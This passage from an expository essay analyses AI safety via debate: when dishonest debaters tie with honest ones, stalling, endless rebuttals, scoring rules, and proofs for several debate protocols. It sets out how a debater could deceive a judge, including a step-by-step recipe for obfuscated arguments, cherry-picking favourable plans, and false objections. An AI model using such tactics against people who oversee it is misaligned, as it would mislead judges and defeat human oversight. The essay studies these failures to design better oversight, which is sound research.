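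In an unstable debate, such as the exclusive-or with a skewed prior, the outcome remains uncertain until the end. With more features, the judge can swing from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other each time a debater reveals a 1, because the judge does not expect another. A more skewed prior widens the interval where the strategies tie. If the judge gives each of the two features a 0.01 probability of being 1, instead of 0.1, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.99.

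Stalling exploits the judge's limited patience. Suppose the question is whether the first feature is above ½, which one argument could settle. The feature is 0.8, so the true answer is 1, and the judge's estimate starts at ½. Kovařík and Carey complicate such a question by adding pairs of features, each consisting of an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. If a problem feature is exactly 1 and the matching fix is not, the answer to the whole question becomes 0. The judge disregards these possibilities at first because they are so improbable. But suppose every problem and fix has occurred, and there are more pairs than each debater has turns.

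A dishonest debater who speaks last can reveal a problem on its final turn, too late for its opponent to reveal the fix, and the judge's belief drops to 0. If the honest debater speaks last, it can fix every problem the opponent raises, but it never has a spare turn to reveal the first feature, so the belief stays at ½. All answers from 0 to ½ therefore tie, and the true answer is outside that range. The result is worse if each problem requires several fixes. Stalling works here because the debate ends too soon, whereas an argument with endless rebuttals would cause trouble however long the debate ran.

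### Last-mover advantage as a warning sign

If both debaters give answers inside the interval, the one who speaks second earns the distance between the two answers. In the exclusive-or example, suppose one debater answers 0.18 and the other 0.9. Whichever speaks second moves the judge to its own answer and earns 0.72. The second speaker therefore wins, and the debaters tie only on average over the two speaking orders.

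Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting bad debates by reversing the order. If this changes the payoffs substantially, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. An interval of width 0.72 must contain an optimal answer with an error of at least 0.36, wherever the truth lies.

The digit game, in which the judge sees only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, offers a rough check on the heuristic. Irving and colleagues used a trained image classifier as the judge and had one honest and one lying debater search for the most persuasive pixels. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance in the six-pixel game, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it spoke second and 87.4% when it spoke first. Without that commitment, the figures were 81.5% and 67.4%. Speaking order therefore mattered more without the commitment, and the honest debater also won less often overall, as the heuristic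 would predict.

However, the test can miss wrong answers. Speaking order makes no difference in the unfair question, the used-car debate or the exclusive-or with even odds, yet the optimal answer is wrong in all three. The test also requires debaters who disagree. If both answer 0.5, neither gains from speaking last, however wide the interval is.

Fixing the speaking order would not remove the tie either. In the exclusive-or example, the second speaker should choose 0.18 or 0.9 with equal probability. The first speaker can answer 0.54, the midpoint, or randomise in any way that stays within the interval and averages 0.54. The first speaker therefore still has infinitely many optimal strategies, but now expects to lose 0.36.

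### What the model leaves out

The judge in feature debate treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them, which causes the result on the unfair question. If any of the ten features had been 0, the debater with the low answer could have won outright by revealing it. A judge who considered why that debater kept revealing irrelevant features would conclude that all ten were 1. A judge cannot draw the same inference for the exclusive-or, where no single feature settles the question.

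Debaters in the model also cannot make false statements about features, or broad claims that an opponent can challenge. Kovařík and Carey think such claims, and the commitments they create, are critical to the success of debate. Such claims would resolve the exclusive-or example. An honest debater could say that both features are 1, and an opponent who disagreed would have to say which one is 0. The judge, who can check one feature per debate, would then check that one. The model is therefore better evidence about debates where the judge can only weigh the evidence presented than about those where the debaters narrow down a disagreement. But narrowing down helps only if it leads to something the judge can check.

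### Questions that no argument can settle

On an unwinnable question, no argument that the rules allow lets the judge tell the right answer from a wrong one. In the simplest example, from Irving and colleagues, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin. Even if both saw it land heads, the debater who says heads can offer the judge no more evidence than the debater who says tails.

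The discussion beneath *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* includes a question whose answer the debaters don't know either, which is what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose he had fish, but no surviving evidence could establish this. A debater who answered "fish" would be correct, but only by guessing. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the honest answer is that current information cannot settle the question, or perhaps a guess based on the typical ancient Greek diet. If the opponent objects, the honest debater can challenge it to do better, and it will fail.

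A debater who saw the coin land heads can honestly say so, while a debater asked about Plato's lunch should admit ignorance. In both cases, what debaters gain by being honest depends on what the judge does when the arguments don't settle the question.

### The judge's default decides whether lies tie

Suppose a weighted coin lands tails 70% of the time, and the judge knows this. The coin has just landed heads, which both debaters saw but the judge never will. The table compares four rules for deciding such a debate. Under every rule except the third, the payoff is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Only the fourth rule allows an answer other than heads or tails, "nobody can show which."

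| Judge's default | Payoff for "heads" (true) against "tails" (false) | Optimal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the winner at random | 0 | "Heads" and "tails" |
| Pick the answer that seemed likelier beforehand | −1 | "Tails" |
| Pay each debater the judge's probability for its answer minus that for the opponent's | −0.4 | "Tails" |
| Let "nobody can show which" beat either definite answer, and otherwise pick at random | 0 | "Nobody can show which" |

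If the judge decides at random, lying does as well as telling the truth. If the judge relies on prior belief, the expected answer wins whether or not it is true. Over many tosses, a debater who always says tails, the result the judge expects, would beat an honest one, winning when the coin lands heads and tying when it lands tails. With a fair coin, prior belief would favour neither side, so truth and lie would tie under the second and third rules too.

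Researchers have proposed versions of all these rules. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), abramdemski asked what a judge should do with claims that nobody has time to test. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, replied that when no debate time remains, the judge should make a best guess and should not accept a claim because of supporting points that are not themselves evident. "I don't know but I suspect X" should then beat "definitely X." In another reply, Vanessa Kosoy suggested that the judge choose the answer that seems more probable and flip a coin in very close cases, or else use the payment rule in the third row.

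Christiano's rule, like feature debate, favours a hedged answer. If debaters could answer with probabilities and scored higher the closer their answers were to the judge's belief, the only optimal answer would be a 70% chance of tails. The judge could reasonably believe this, but both debaters have better information.

The judge could also declare a draw. Shah suggested letting the judge say "I don't know," with the debaters sharing the reward or receiving none. In a zero-sum game, a draw is worth the same to the debaters as a coin flip, so honest and dishonest play still tie. The user benefits by getting no verdict instead of one that is wrong half the time. Penalising both debaters for an inconclusive debate would change their incentives, but the game would no longer be zero-sum. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters might then cooperate by not pointing out each other's errors.

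The rule for identical answers also matters. In the discussion that abramdemski started, Kovařík suggested that two debaters who give the same answer could draw. abramdemski worried that such debates would provide no training signal, and described an alternative in which the first debater to answer wins if the answers match. This rule is meant to encourage debaters to search for better answers, but if the first debater has already given the best one, the second debater's best strategy is to find a plausible lie. With the hidden coin and random verdicts, a second debater who agrees that it landed heads is certain to lose, while one who says tails wins half the time, so the rule would turn a tie between honesty and lying into a strict incentive to lie.

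### Rewarding justified ignorance

Irving and colleagues would reward a plea of ignorance only if the debater can defend it, so the opponent can dispute it. They illustrate this with a debate about who would win a long game, where the debate has room for at most 100 moves. Alice says that the game will take too long to resolve. They then play the game, and Alice tries to delay while Bob tries to win quickly. Bob shows that the debate could settle the question if he wins within 100 moves, and otherwise Alice shows that it could not.

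The same test can apply to less formal questions. Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to judge with confidence which is the better vacation. Bob would then need to find an advantage of Bali that, in the judge's mind, no advantage of Alaska offsets. For the question about Plato's lunch, the opponent would need to produce evidence, and the test works only if the judge rejects made-up evidence.

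Irving and colleagues recognise that this reward is hard to balance. To see what a good balance requires, suppose a plea of ignorance beats a definite answer with probability *p* on unwinnable questions, and beats the true answer with probability *q* on questions that a debater could settle. The plea's expected reward is then 2*p* − 1 on the first kind of question and 2*q* − 1 on the second.

Pleading ignorance is the best strategy on unwinnable questions only if *p* is above ½. If *p* is below ½, definite answers win, and the truth and the lie tie again. On questions that a debater could settle, honesty beats pleading ignorance only if *q* is below ½. If *q* is exactly ½, the two tie, as they did in the earlier three-strategy game. The judge must therefore tell the two types of question apart more often than not, with the debaters' help. Being more lenient or stricter about ignorance in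 general is not enough, because it moves *p* and *q* in the same direction.

As Irving and colleagues point out, it would be obvious if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. The opposite failure, in which a debater answers when it should have admitted ignorance, may not be obvious if its opponent cannot win by pointing this out. A designer who corrects only the obvious failure will make the judge stricter about ignorance, which lowers *p* along with *q*. If *p* falls below ½, debaters will go back to answering unwinnable questions confidently, and false answers will earn as much as true ones.

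## Arguments from endless rebuttals and hidden flaws

Debaters in feature debate can only reveal true facts, and they have a limited number of turns. In an ordinary argument, a debater can also answer a good point with a bad one that sounds convincing, and the opponent can reply to that. Whether a dishonest debater then ties with an honest one depends on how long the replies can continue and whether debaters can find the flaws in them.

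Abram Demski took up this problem in 2020 in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Many arguments for debate assume factored cognition, the hypothesis that people could settle hard questions by breaking them into steps small enough to check. Demski wanted an argument that did not need this assumption, so he built one on defeaters, which are replies that make the judge reject the argument they answer. He assumed that every bad argument has an honest defeater, since it is unclear what would make an argument bad if nobody could explain what was wrong with it. But he allowed that a good argument may have a dishonest defeater, which at first convinces the judge. Rohin Shah disputed the implications in the comments, and the two ended up agreeing on most of them.

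### When rebuttals run out and when they don't

Shah distinguished three cases, and the trees below are minimal examples of each. The first debater gives an answer, the debaters take turns rebutting each other, and the judge sides with the last unrebutted argument. The numbers are the first debater's payoffs.

In the first case, every chain of rebuttals ends before the debate does:

```
First debater's answer
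├── True
│   ├── opponent concedes                            +1
│   └── dishonest rebuttal → honest reply → end      +1
└── False
    ├── opponent concedes                            +1
    └── honest rebuttal → end                        −1
```

The true answer wins whatever the opponent does, and the false answer loses to an opponent who knows the rebuttal. Shah concluded that honesty is the only equilibrium. In this tree, that holds for the first debater, who tells the truth in every equilibrium. But the second debater loses to a true answer with either reply, and so is indifferent between them, like any player in a lost position.

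The length of the debate also matters. If this debate ended after two statements, the dishonest rebuttal would go unchallenged, and the first debater would lose whichever answer it gave.

In the second case, every argument has a defeater:

```
First debater's answer
├── True
│   ├── opponent concedes                            +1
│   └── rebuttal → rebuttal → rebuttal → …            0
└── False
    ├── opponent concedes                            +1
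    └── rebuttal → rebuttal → rebuttal → …            0
```

In the argument from endless rebuttals, the debater who speaks last wins. If each debater is equally likely to speak last, both answers have an expected payoff of 0, so lying does as well as honesty.

The third case lies in between. Most chains end quickly, but some never do:

```
First debater's answer
├── True              rebuttal → rebuttal → …         0
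├── Crude falsehood   honest rebuttal → end          −1
└── Subtle falsehood  rebuttal → rebuttal → …         0
```

Here honesty beats the crude falsehood and ties with the subtle one. Shah described this case as one where honesty is usually advantageous, but a dishonest strategy can sometimes replace it and achieve the same value. The tie in this tree requires that the liar can defend the falsehood forever and that the opponent can attack the truth forever. If the true answer had even one defence that nobody could rebut, it would score +1 and the tie would disappear.

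### A beaten debater has nothing to lose

Shah initially argued that an honest debater always has a reply, because Demski had assumed that every argument has a defeater. Demski answered that only dishonest arguments have honest defeaters. If the opponent has told the truth, an honest debater can only concede, whereas a dishonest one can continue. When the only verdict comes at the end, a debater that would otherwise lose does no worse by lying. If rebuttals never run out, lying gives it an even chance of having the last word.

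Shah replied that this problem arises only for a debater whose opponent is already honest. The first debater still answers truthfully, so people could use its answers and ignore the second debater's lies. Demski accepted that this is an equilibrium but called it "extremely weak," because the second debater does equally well by lying or conceding. If one model is trained to play both roles, Shah's defence also requires that learning to lie when it speaks second doesn't lead it to lie when it speaks first.

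Demski then asked whether honesty might be evolutionarily stable, meaning that no small group with a different strategy could spread through an honest population. Honesty seemed to have a chance, since lies achieve nothing against opponents who refute them all. But he noticed that a policy of being honest except when one would otherwise have to concede can still enter the population. Against perfect opponents it earns exactly what honesty earns, so honest players have no advantage that would eliminate it.

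The opportunistic policy does better against imperfect opponents. Suppose the first debater always tells the truth but fails to refute 5% of the lies told in reply. An opportunist then wins 5% of the debates that an honest debater would concede. Each debater speaks second in half of the debates, so an opportunist averages +0.05 per debate against honest opponents, who average 0 among themselves. Opportunists also average 0 against each other, while honest debaters average −0.05 against opportunists. The policy would therefore spread until nobody conceded.

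### Charging debaters for each failed rebuttal

To fix this, Demski proposed scoring every rebuttal separately, so that a debater who is already behind still has something to lose. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one, assuming that nobody will defeat the new statement. The points accumulate, and the debate can stop at random after any turn.

A simple scoring rule would give a debater one point for defeating an argument and take one point from the opponent. But a debater who lies gains a point and then loses it when the opponent refutes the lie, which is no worse than conceding. If the debate ends before the refutation, or the opponent doesn't find it, the liar keeps the point.

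Demski therefore proposed taking two points from the loser while still giving the winner one. The table shows how much a losing debater gains on average by telling one more convincing lie instead of conceding, if the exchange ends once the opponent has had a chance to refute the lie.

| Chance that the opponent refutes the lie | Single verdict (+1 or −1) | +1/−1 per rebuttal | +1/−2 per rebuttal |
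|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 90% | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| 50% | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 25% | +1.5 | +0.75 | +0.5 |

Only the last rule ever makes conceding better than lying, and it does so when the opponent refutes more than half of all lies.

Shah objected that the rule deters honest rebuttals in the same way. Suppose the first debater lies and the second knows the honest defeater, but expects the first to answer it with another convincing lie. If that second lie is more than 50% likely, the second debater loses points on average by speaking up, so it concedes and the false answer goes unchallenged. In a zero-sum debate, it would at least have tried to rebut the lie. Demski agreed that this was "really bad." His rule requires liars to have less than a 50% chance of defeating any honest rebuttal, which he considered a demanding requirement.

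The rule also means the game is no longer zero-sum, because each successful rebuttal destroys a point. In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with $100 they found. One AI recommends a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move somewhere that bans pets, and recommends donuts for colleagues. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts, and the second concedes. Both finish on −1, but they would have finished on 0 if the second AI had conceded immediately.

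Kovařík had already argued that debate must stay zero-sum to prevent such incentives, and *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes his example. A debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carries a 10% risk of confusing the judge. Suppose the debaters start out even and the 5 points apply only if the judge is not confused. The debater would then win 49.5% of the time, lose 40.5% and confuse the judge the other 10%. If confusion counts as a draw, pointing out the flaw is worthwhile. If confusion counts as a loss for both, the debater's chance of winning falls from 50% to 49.5%, so it does better by keeping quiet.

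Demski granted that this criticism applies to his game whenever the debaters are not already honest. If convincing lies are always available, each debater can repeatedly gain a point while the other loses two, much as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and resigning early is a reasonable way to limit losses. Honest debaters would also resign early, because they would have nothing to dispute. A designer who saw only that debates were short could not tell whether the debaters were honest, and short debates provide little practice in refuting lies.

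He did see one advantage. If designers could detect when a network is planning to deceive, they could penalise it freely under his rule, because both debaters are supposed to be honest. In ordinary debate, such a penalty could stop training from making progress, because the second debater often has to find a plausible lie to have any chance.

Demski later added a note to the post, conceding that he had given little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. The scoring was meant to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever, but if a debater can argue forever, changing the score does not help the judge recognise which side is honest.

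### Could any scoring rule make honesty the only equilibrium?

Shah argued that if every argument has a defeater, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions could favor honest play over dishonest play. Under Demski's assumptions, honest arguments differ from dishonest ones in that at least some of them have no defeater. Without that difference, the debaters can see only that they may make statements and that every statement can be defeated. They cannot tell from the game which statements are honest, so for any honest policy there should be an equivalent one that is at least sometimes dishonest. Shah suspected that play would settle into either the first debater saying something and the second conceding, or both producing arbitrary rebuttals until the debate ends. Demski accepted the argument for sufficiently capable players.

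The argument needs a stronger premise than "every argument has a defeater". If each true answer has one convincing defeater and each false answer has ten, a judge could ask both debaters for as many defeaters of the other's answer as they can find, and favour the answer with fewer. A debater with a true answer would then beat one with a false answer, although debaters would still use dishonest defeaters against true answers.

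A similar difference arises if the judge accepts honest rebuttals more often than dishonest ones. Shah's conclusion holds when swapping honest and dishonest arguments doesn't affect the score, as with duplicate rows of a payoff matrix. How closely real arguments resemble this worst case is an empirical question. Shah also noted that information from outside the debate could help identify good arguments.

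Demski thought it prudent to assume that a clever enough adversary could find a convincing reply to anything. As a fallback, he suggested that honest defeaters might be much easier to find than dishonest ones. Debaters in training might then learn to be honest even though perfect players would have no reason to. He compared honesty to a basin that debaters could not easily leave, because lying a little would fail and they would have to learn to lie well all at once.

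The difficulty of coming up with lies may help the honest debater less as both debaters improve. Suppose each debater gets up to five rebuttals and loses as soon as it cannot find one, and whoever speaks last wins if the debate reaches the limit. If the honest debater finds a rebuttal 90% of the time and the liar 60%, fewer than 5% of debates reach the limit, and the honest debater wins most of the rest. If better training raises these rates to 99% and 98%, the liar still fails twice as often, but 86% of debates reach the limit and are decided by who speaks last.

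### Flaws that neither debater can find

So far, a debater who knows that an argument is wrong has been able to look for a specific fault. In Demski's example, a debater claims to be unable to do this. One debater shows that 2 + 2 = 4 by breaking the sum into smaller sums. The other argues separately that the answer is 5, and says that the first argument must contain a mistake but is too long to examine. The judge can reject this excuse when the sums are this small, but it could be true of a longer argument.

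In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe running into this problem in debates between people (see also Filan's 2021 interview with Barnes). The debaters argued about physics problems, such as ones involving icebergs or a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly but missed at least one easy physics problem. The researchers wanted judges who could follow an argument but could not work out the answer themselves.

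Dishonest debaters first exploited the format by avoiding precise answers and steering the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. Barnes and Christiano responded by requiring each side to list specific claims. Debaters could object to each other's claims, and the debate then continued on one disputed claim at a time. Dishonest debaters could now stall by returning to the same question whenever they controlled the next step. To prevent this, the researchers deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate went next.

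These changes did not stop what the researchers called obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the few false steps are among the many true ones. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Demski's assumption that bad arguments have honest defeaters still holds, since someone who found a false step could point it out, but finding one is difficult.

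A liar can defend a false claim F with a simple method from formal logic. The liar picks an unrelated statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F." Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false, and if A is true, the second is false because F is false. The liar then supports each assertion with two more, built in the same way from new statements with even odds. Exactly one of the four new assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false. The liar believes each of them is very probably true, and is dishonest only about the conclusion.

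In ordinary language, the liar picks a relevant sub-claim that is strong enough to support the answer, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Repeating this many times has the same effect as the logical recipe.

Another example is RSA-2048, a very large number that is not prime. An honest debater can prove this with a test that doesn't reveal the factors. A liar picks a number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't reliably say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular argument to succeed, because the judge may understand that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, and that the honest debater's failure to identify a false claim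 therefore means little.

Obfuscated arguments were harder to recognise in physics because some honest arguments were also long and depended on nearly every step. One honest argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. A liar's argument does not reflect how anyone would have reached the conclusion, but an expert who relies on intuition must also give a layperson an argument that differs from the expert's own reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same problem for AI debaters. A computation that an AI can judge in a short form may be far too long to write out in a form that people can judge.

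An honest debater might try to persuade the judge that the opponent's argument is obfuscated. In the discussion of the physics debates, a reader suggested debating this question. The reply was that an expert may think so only because, after working on many physics problems, they find one approach messier than another, and that debate is poorly suited to justifying that kind of knowledge.

### When an obfuscated argument ties and when it wins

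Take the argument with 1,024 assertions, one of them false, and compare it with an honest argument of the same length in which all are true. The opponent says only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge has time to check one assertion, chosen at random, and rejects the argument if that assertion is false. Otherwise the result depends on the judge's default:

| If the checked assertion is true, the judge | Honest argument wins | Obfuscated argument wins |
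|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument | 100% | 99.9% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 49.95% |
| Rejects the argument | 0% | 0% |

The two ways of presenting an argument, honesty and obfuscation, score within a tenth of a percentage point of each other in every row, and they tie exactly if the judge always rejects. If the judge accepts arguments by default, a liar beats an honest opponent almost every time. Rejecting arguments by default stops the liar, but it lets a dishonest critic defeat any long honest argument by insisting that it contains a mistake.

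The liar can also win outright through overconfidence. Suppose both debaters state the probability that the checked assertion is true, and the judge picks whoever seems closer to the truth. The honest debater admits a 1 in 1,024 chance that the assertion is false, while the liar claims to be certain. The assertion is usually true, so the liar wins 1,023 times out of 1,024. Barnes and Christiano identified this flaw in rewarding debaters for winning and proposed scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities instead. The honest debater then has the higher expected score, but only because of the rare debates in which the judge checks the false assertion.

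Such a rule also requires a judge who can detect small differences in probability. In one of the honest physics arguments, the largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

The experiments are better evidence that obfuscated arguments exist than of how often they succeed. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying, but they give examples rather than win rates. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. It was also less clear how much obfuscated arguments helped liars in free-form debates, because liars had so many other ways to mislead.

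Long arguments can still be safe if a few mistakes do not overturn them. Suppose an argument's conclusion can be false only if at least 10% of its steps are false. A judge who checks 22 random steps of an argument with a false conclusion will find a mistake about 90% of the time, however long the argument is. Protocols designed to prevent obfuscation therefore have to exclude arguments in which a single hidden mistake can change the answer, or give debaters a way to find that mistake.

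## What proofs about debate protocols leave undetermined

Researchers have designed several debate protocols that provably lead to correct verdicts, each with its own defence against obfuscated arguments. The proofs concern idealised debates, in which each question has a definite yes-or-no answer and human judgement is an oracle that the judge can consult on one simple question at a time. In this setting, we can work out exactly which dishonest strategies a proof rules out and which it leaves tied with honesty. In each of the three main protocols, Alice defends an answer and Bob tests it.

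### Completeness and soundness

Completeness and soundness come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) gives the usual thresholds. A proof system is complete if the verifier accepts a true claim from a truthful prover with probability at least 2/3. It is sound if no prover can make the verifier accept a false claim with probability above 1/3.

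Soundness can be defined without an opponent, but debate relies on one, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* adapts the definitions of completeness and soundness. Alice always argues for yes and Bob for no. The protocol is complete if, whenever the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least *c* against every possible Bob. It is sound if, whenever the right answer is no, an honest Bob limits every possible Alice's chance of winning to at most *s*. *c* must be above ½ and *s* below it.

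Completeness and soundness each require only that the debater on the correct side has a good honest strategy. A protocol can be complete even if Alice can defend a true answer dishonestly and win just as often. Soundness limits a lying Alice only when Bob plays well, so she may still beat him if he is careless or dishonest.

Together, though, completeness and soundness rule out a tie between defending the true answer and defending the false one. Suppose Alice can choose which answer to defend, and the protocol is complete and sound for both. If she defends the true answer, she can win with probability at least *c* whatever Bob does. If she defends the false one, she wins with probability at most *s* against an honest Bob. Since *c* is greater than *s*, no optimal strategy gives the false answer. The two properties don't determine how Alice defends the true answer, or what Bob does when he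 has no honest objection.

### Doubly-efficient debate

This protocol applies to questions that people could settle by following an agreed procedure, some of whose steps call for human judgement. It is doubly efficient because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs much computation. In its simplest form:

1. Alice writes out the result of every step of the procedure, ending in yes.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier results it depends on.
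3. The judge checks only that step. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If the answer is yes, Alice can write a correct record and win every time. If the answer is no, any record that ends in yes must contain a wrong step, which Bob can find by running the procedure himself, so he wins every time. The judge consults human judgement only a fixed number of times, however long the procedure is. The main drawback is that Alice must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check.

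Besides completeness, the proof implies that the correct record is Alice's only optimal way to defend a true answer, provided the procedure is fixed and each step has only one right result. Any incorrect record has a first wrong step, and Bob wins if he names it. An incorrect record can therefore tie with the correct one only if Bob misses the mistake.

This uniqueness disappears when Alice can choose part of the argument. In an extension of the protocol, she first proposes a solution, and any solution that passes the procedure's checks guarantees her a win. One of the paper's motivating examples is an AI system that drafts a law or a contract. If a hundred drafts would pass every check, all hundred do equally well whatever strategy Bob uses. Alice could pick the one whose wording favours a particular company, if no check covers that.

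Another example is the question of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice proposes a plan for reviewing the literature and then carries it out. In the formal definition, the right answer is yes if at least one acceptable plan leads to yes. Alice could therefore try a hundred acceptable plans, present the one with the most convenient result, and do as well as if she had chosen that plan in advance. Li and colleagues note that a research task may implicitly forbid a similar practice, calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. A debate can enforce such a rule only if the procedure includes it.

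Bob's strategies tie for a different reason. When the record is correct, he loses whichever step he names, because every step is right. The simple protocol doesn't let him concede instead. In a second version, for uncertain human judgements, Alice states the probability of each result and a random draw determines the result. Bob can stop the debate to allege that a probability is wrong, and the judge then tests the allegation by sampling human opinions. Bob can also stay silent, but silence can be worse than a false accusation.

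Suppose the last step is an uncertain human judgement and the draw comes out as yes. If Bob stays silent, he loses. If he alleges a mistake that he knows Alice did not make, a misleading sample may let him win. The proof limits this chance to 2%, but any chance of winning makes the false allegation better for him than silence. This version also guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, so some dishonest defence of a true answer might win more often. The theorem therefore does not establish that honesty is optimal.

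Bob's conduct matters after training because the paper proposes that users then trust Alice's output without human checks unless Bob points out a flaw. Suppose Bob has learned to name the real mistake whenever there is one and to invent one whenever there isn't. He does at least as well in training as a Bob who objects only to real mistakes, but because he always objects, users can't tell from his objections whether Alice's output is flawed.

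### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lets Alice defend an answer without writing out the whole argument, and Bob does not have to find her mistakes. Alice first answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw from Bob's probability earns Alice a small payment if it matches her answer. Each round then proceeds as follows:

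1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim down into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. If these imply a correction in the direction Alice predicted, Bob pays her. If they imply the opposite, she pays Bob.
5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.

The stakes grow each round, and in the last round the judge compares Bob's probability with human judgement. If Alice uses an obfuscated argument in which exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little.

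The protocol only works for stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ*e* whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *e*. A lower ρ means a more robust argument. A July 2026 revision introduced this definition and corrected an error that the original definition had caused in the main theorem.

If the debate has *d* levels of subclaims, an Alice who answers truthfully and uses stable arguments earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average against every Bob, except on a small share of questions. If Alice is sometimes wrong, some Bob can reduce her average payoff roughly in proportion to her share of wrong answers. The paper shows that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply, Alice answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly. Here ε is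 a small number that sets how closely the assumptions must hold.

This result covers all such equilibria, so it is stronger than a proof that a good strategy exists. The 5ε comes from comparing two payoffs, measured in units of 1/ρ^(*d*+1). If Alice is truthful, she earns at least 1 − 2ε, because the assumptions may fail on some questions. If she is wrong on a share γ of questions, she earns at most 1 − γ + 2ε. One ε accounts for the limits of Bob's estimates, and the other for his reply being only approximately the best. In an approximate equilibrium, Alice's payoff can be at most ε below what she would earn by being truthful, so γ is less than 5ε.

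However, the unit may be tiny. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it is 1/256. To limit wrong answers to 5%, ε must be 1%, so both players must come within 1/25,600 of their best possible payoffs. The share of questions without a stable argument and the share on which Alice cannot answer every subclaim must each be no more than 1 in 25,600. In this example, being wrong on 5% of questions lowers Alice's payoff by only about 0.0002 per debate, which is close to a tie.

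The guarantee is also an average over questions, so all the wrong answers could concern one subject, perhaps the one where they do the most damage. The theorem doesn't determine which argument Alice will use if she knows several stable arguments for a true answer, because each gives her the same guarantee.

The paper's completeness proof also does not require every statement to be honest. It constructs an Alice who always says that Bob's probability is too low if the truth is yes and too high if the truth is no, even when his probability is exactly right. Her false statement does not lower her payoff if his next estimates are also accurate. Saying "about right" would give her at least as high a payoff in these cases.

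We can learn even less about Bob's honesty. Alice only has to be unable to distinguish his probabilities from the true ones, and whether she can depends on her strategy. The proof constructs Bob with a method that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it in practice. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training would still have to find him.

### Honesty as a dominant strategy

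Li and colleagues simplify Bob's task further and prove a guarantee for each individual question. Their protocol uses fractional block sensitivity, a measure of how easily a few hidden errors could overturn a conclusion. It is mathematically equivalent to the stability number ρ. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice states her answer.
2. She breaks the claim down into subclaims and marks each as true or false. Under a rule agreed in advance, her marks must imply her answer.
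3. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the argument. If it exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice breaks that one down in turn.
5. After *d* rounds, a human judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her mark was right.

If a suitable breakdown exists at every level, an honest Alice wins whatever Bob does. If her original answer is wrong, each round gives Bob at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a subclaim she has marked wrongly, so over *d* rounds she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this minimum is 1 in 64, so about 293 repetitions would catch a wrong answer 99% of the time.

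Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it does at least as well as every alternative against every opponent. This allows ties between strategies, which only strict dominance would rule out. For example, if Alice could support a true claim either study by study or country by country, and both breakdowns were accurate and robust, she would win every time with either one.

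Honesty is only approximately dominant for Bob. If Alice always makes the same false marks and Bob knows them, he can follow them down to the last subclaim and win at the first attempt. If he follows the prescribed probabilities instead, he may win only one attempt in 64. Repeated attempts nearly close this gap, because one success is enough to expose Alice.

Bob also has a more basic reason to be indifferent. On any question with a suitable breakdown, Alice can always win by giving the true answer. When she does, Bob loses however he plays, so even picking subclaims carelessly is optimal for him, and an honest Alice and a careless Bob are in equilibrium. Alice still gives the right answer in every equilibrium, because a wrong answer would sometimes lose to a Bob who plays the prescribed strategy.

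### Fourteen false marks in support of a true claim

The paper illustrates the protocol with a claim about 99 published papers. The claim counts as true if a majority of the papers are correct and support it. Suppose 80 papers meet both conditions. Alice marks 66 of these as supporting the claim and falsely marks the other 14 as not supporting it. She correctly marks the remaining 19 as not supporting it. Her marks still imply the right answer, so the only question is whether Bob will catch the 14 lies.

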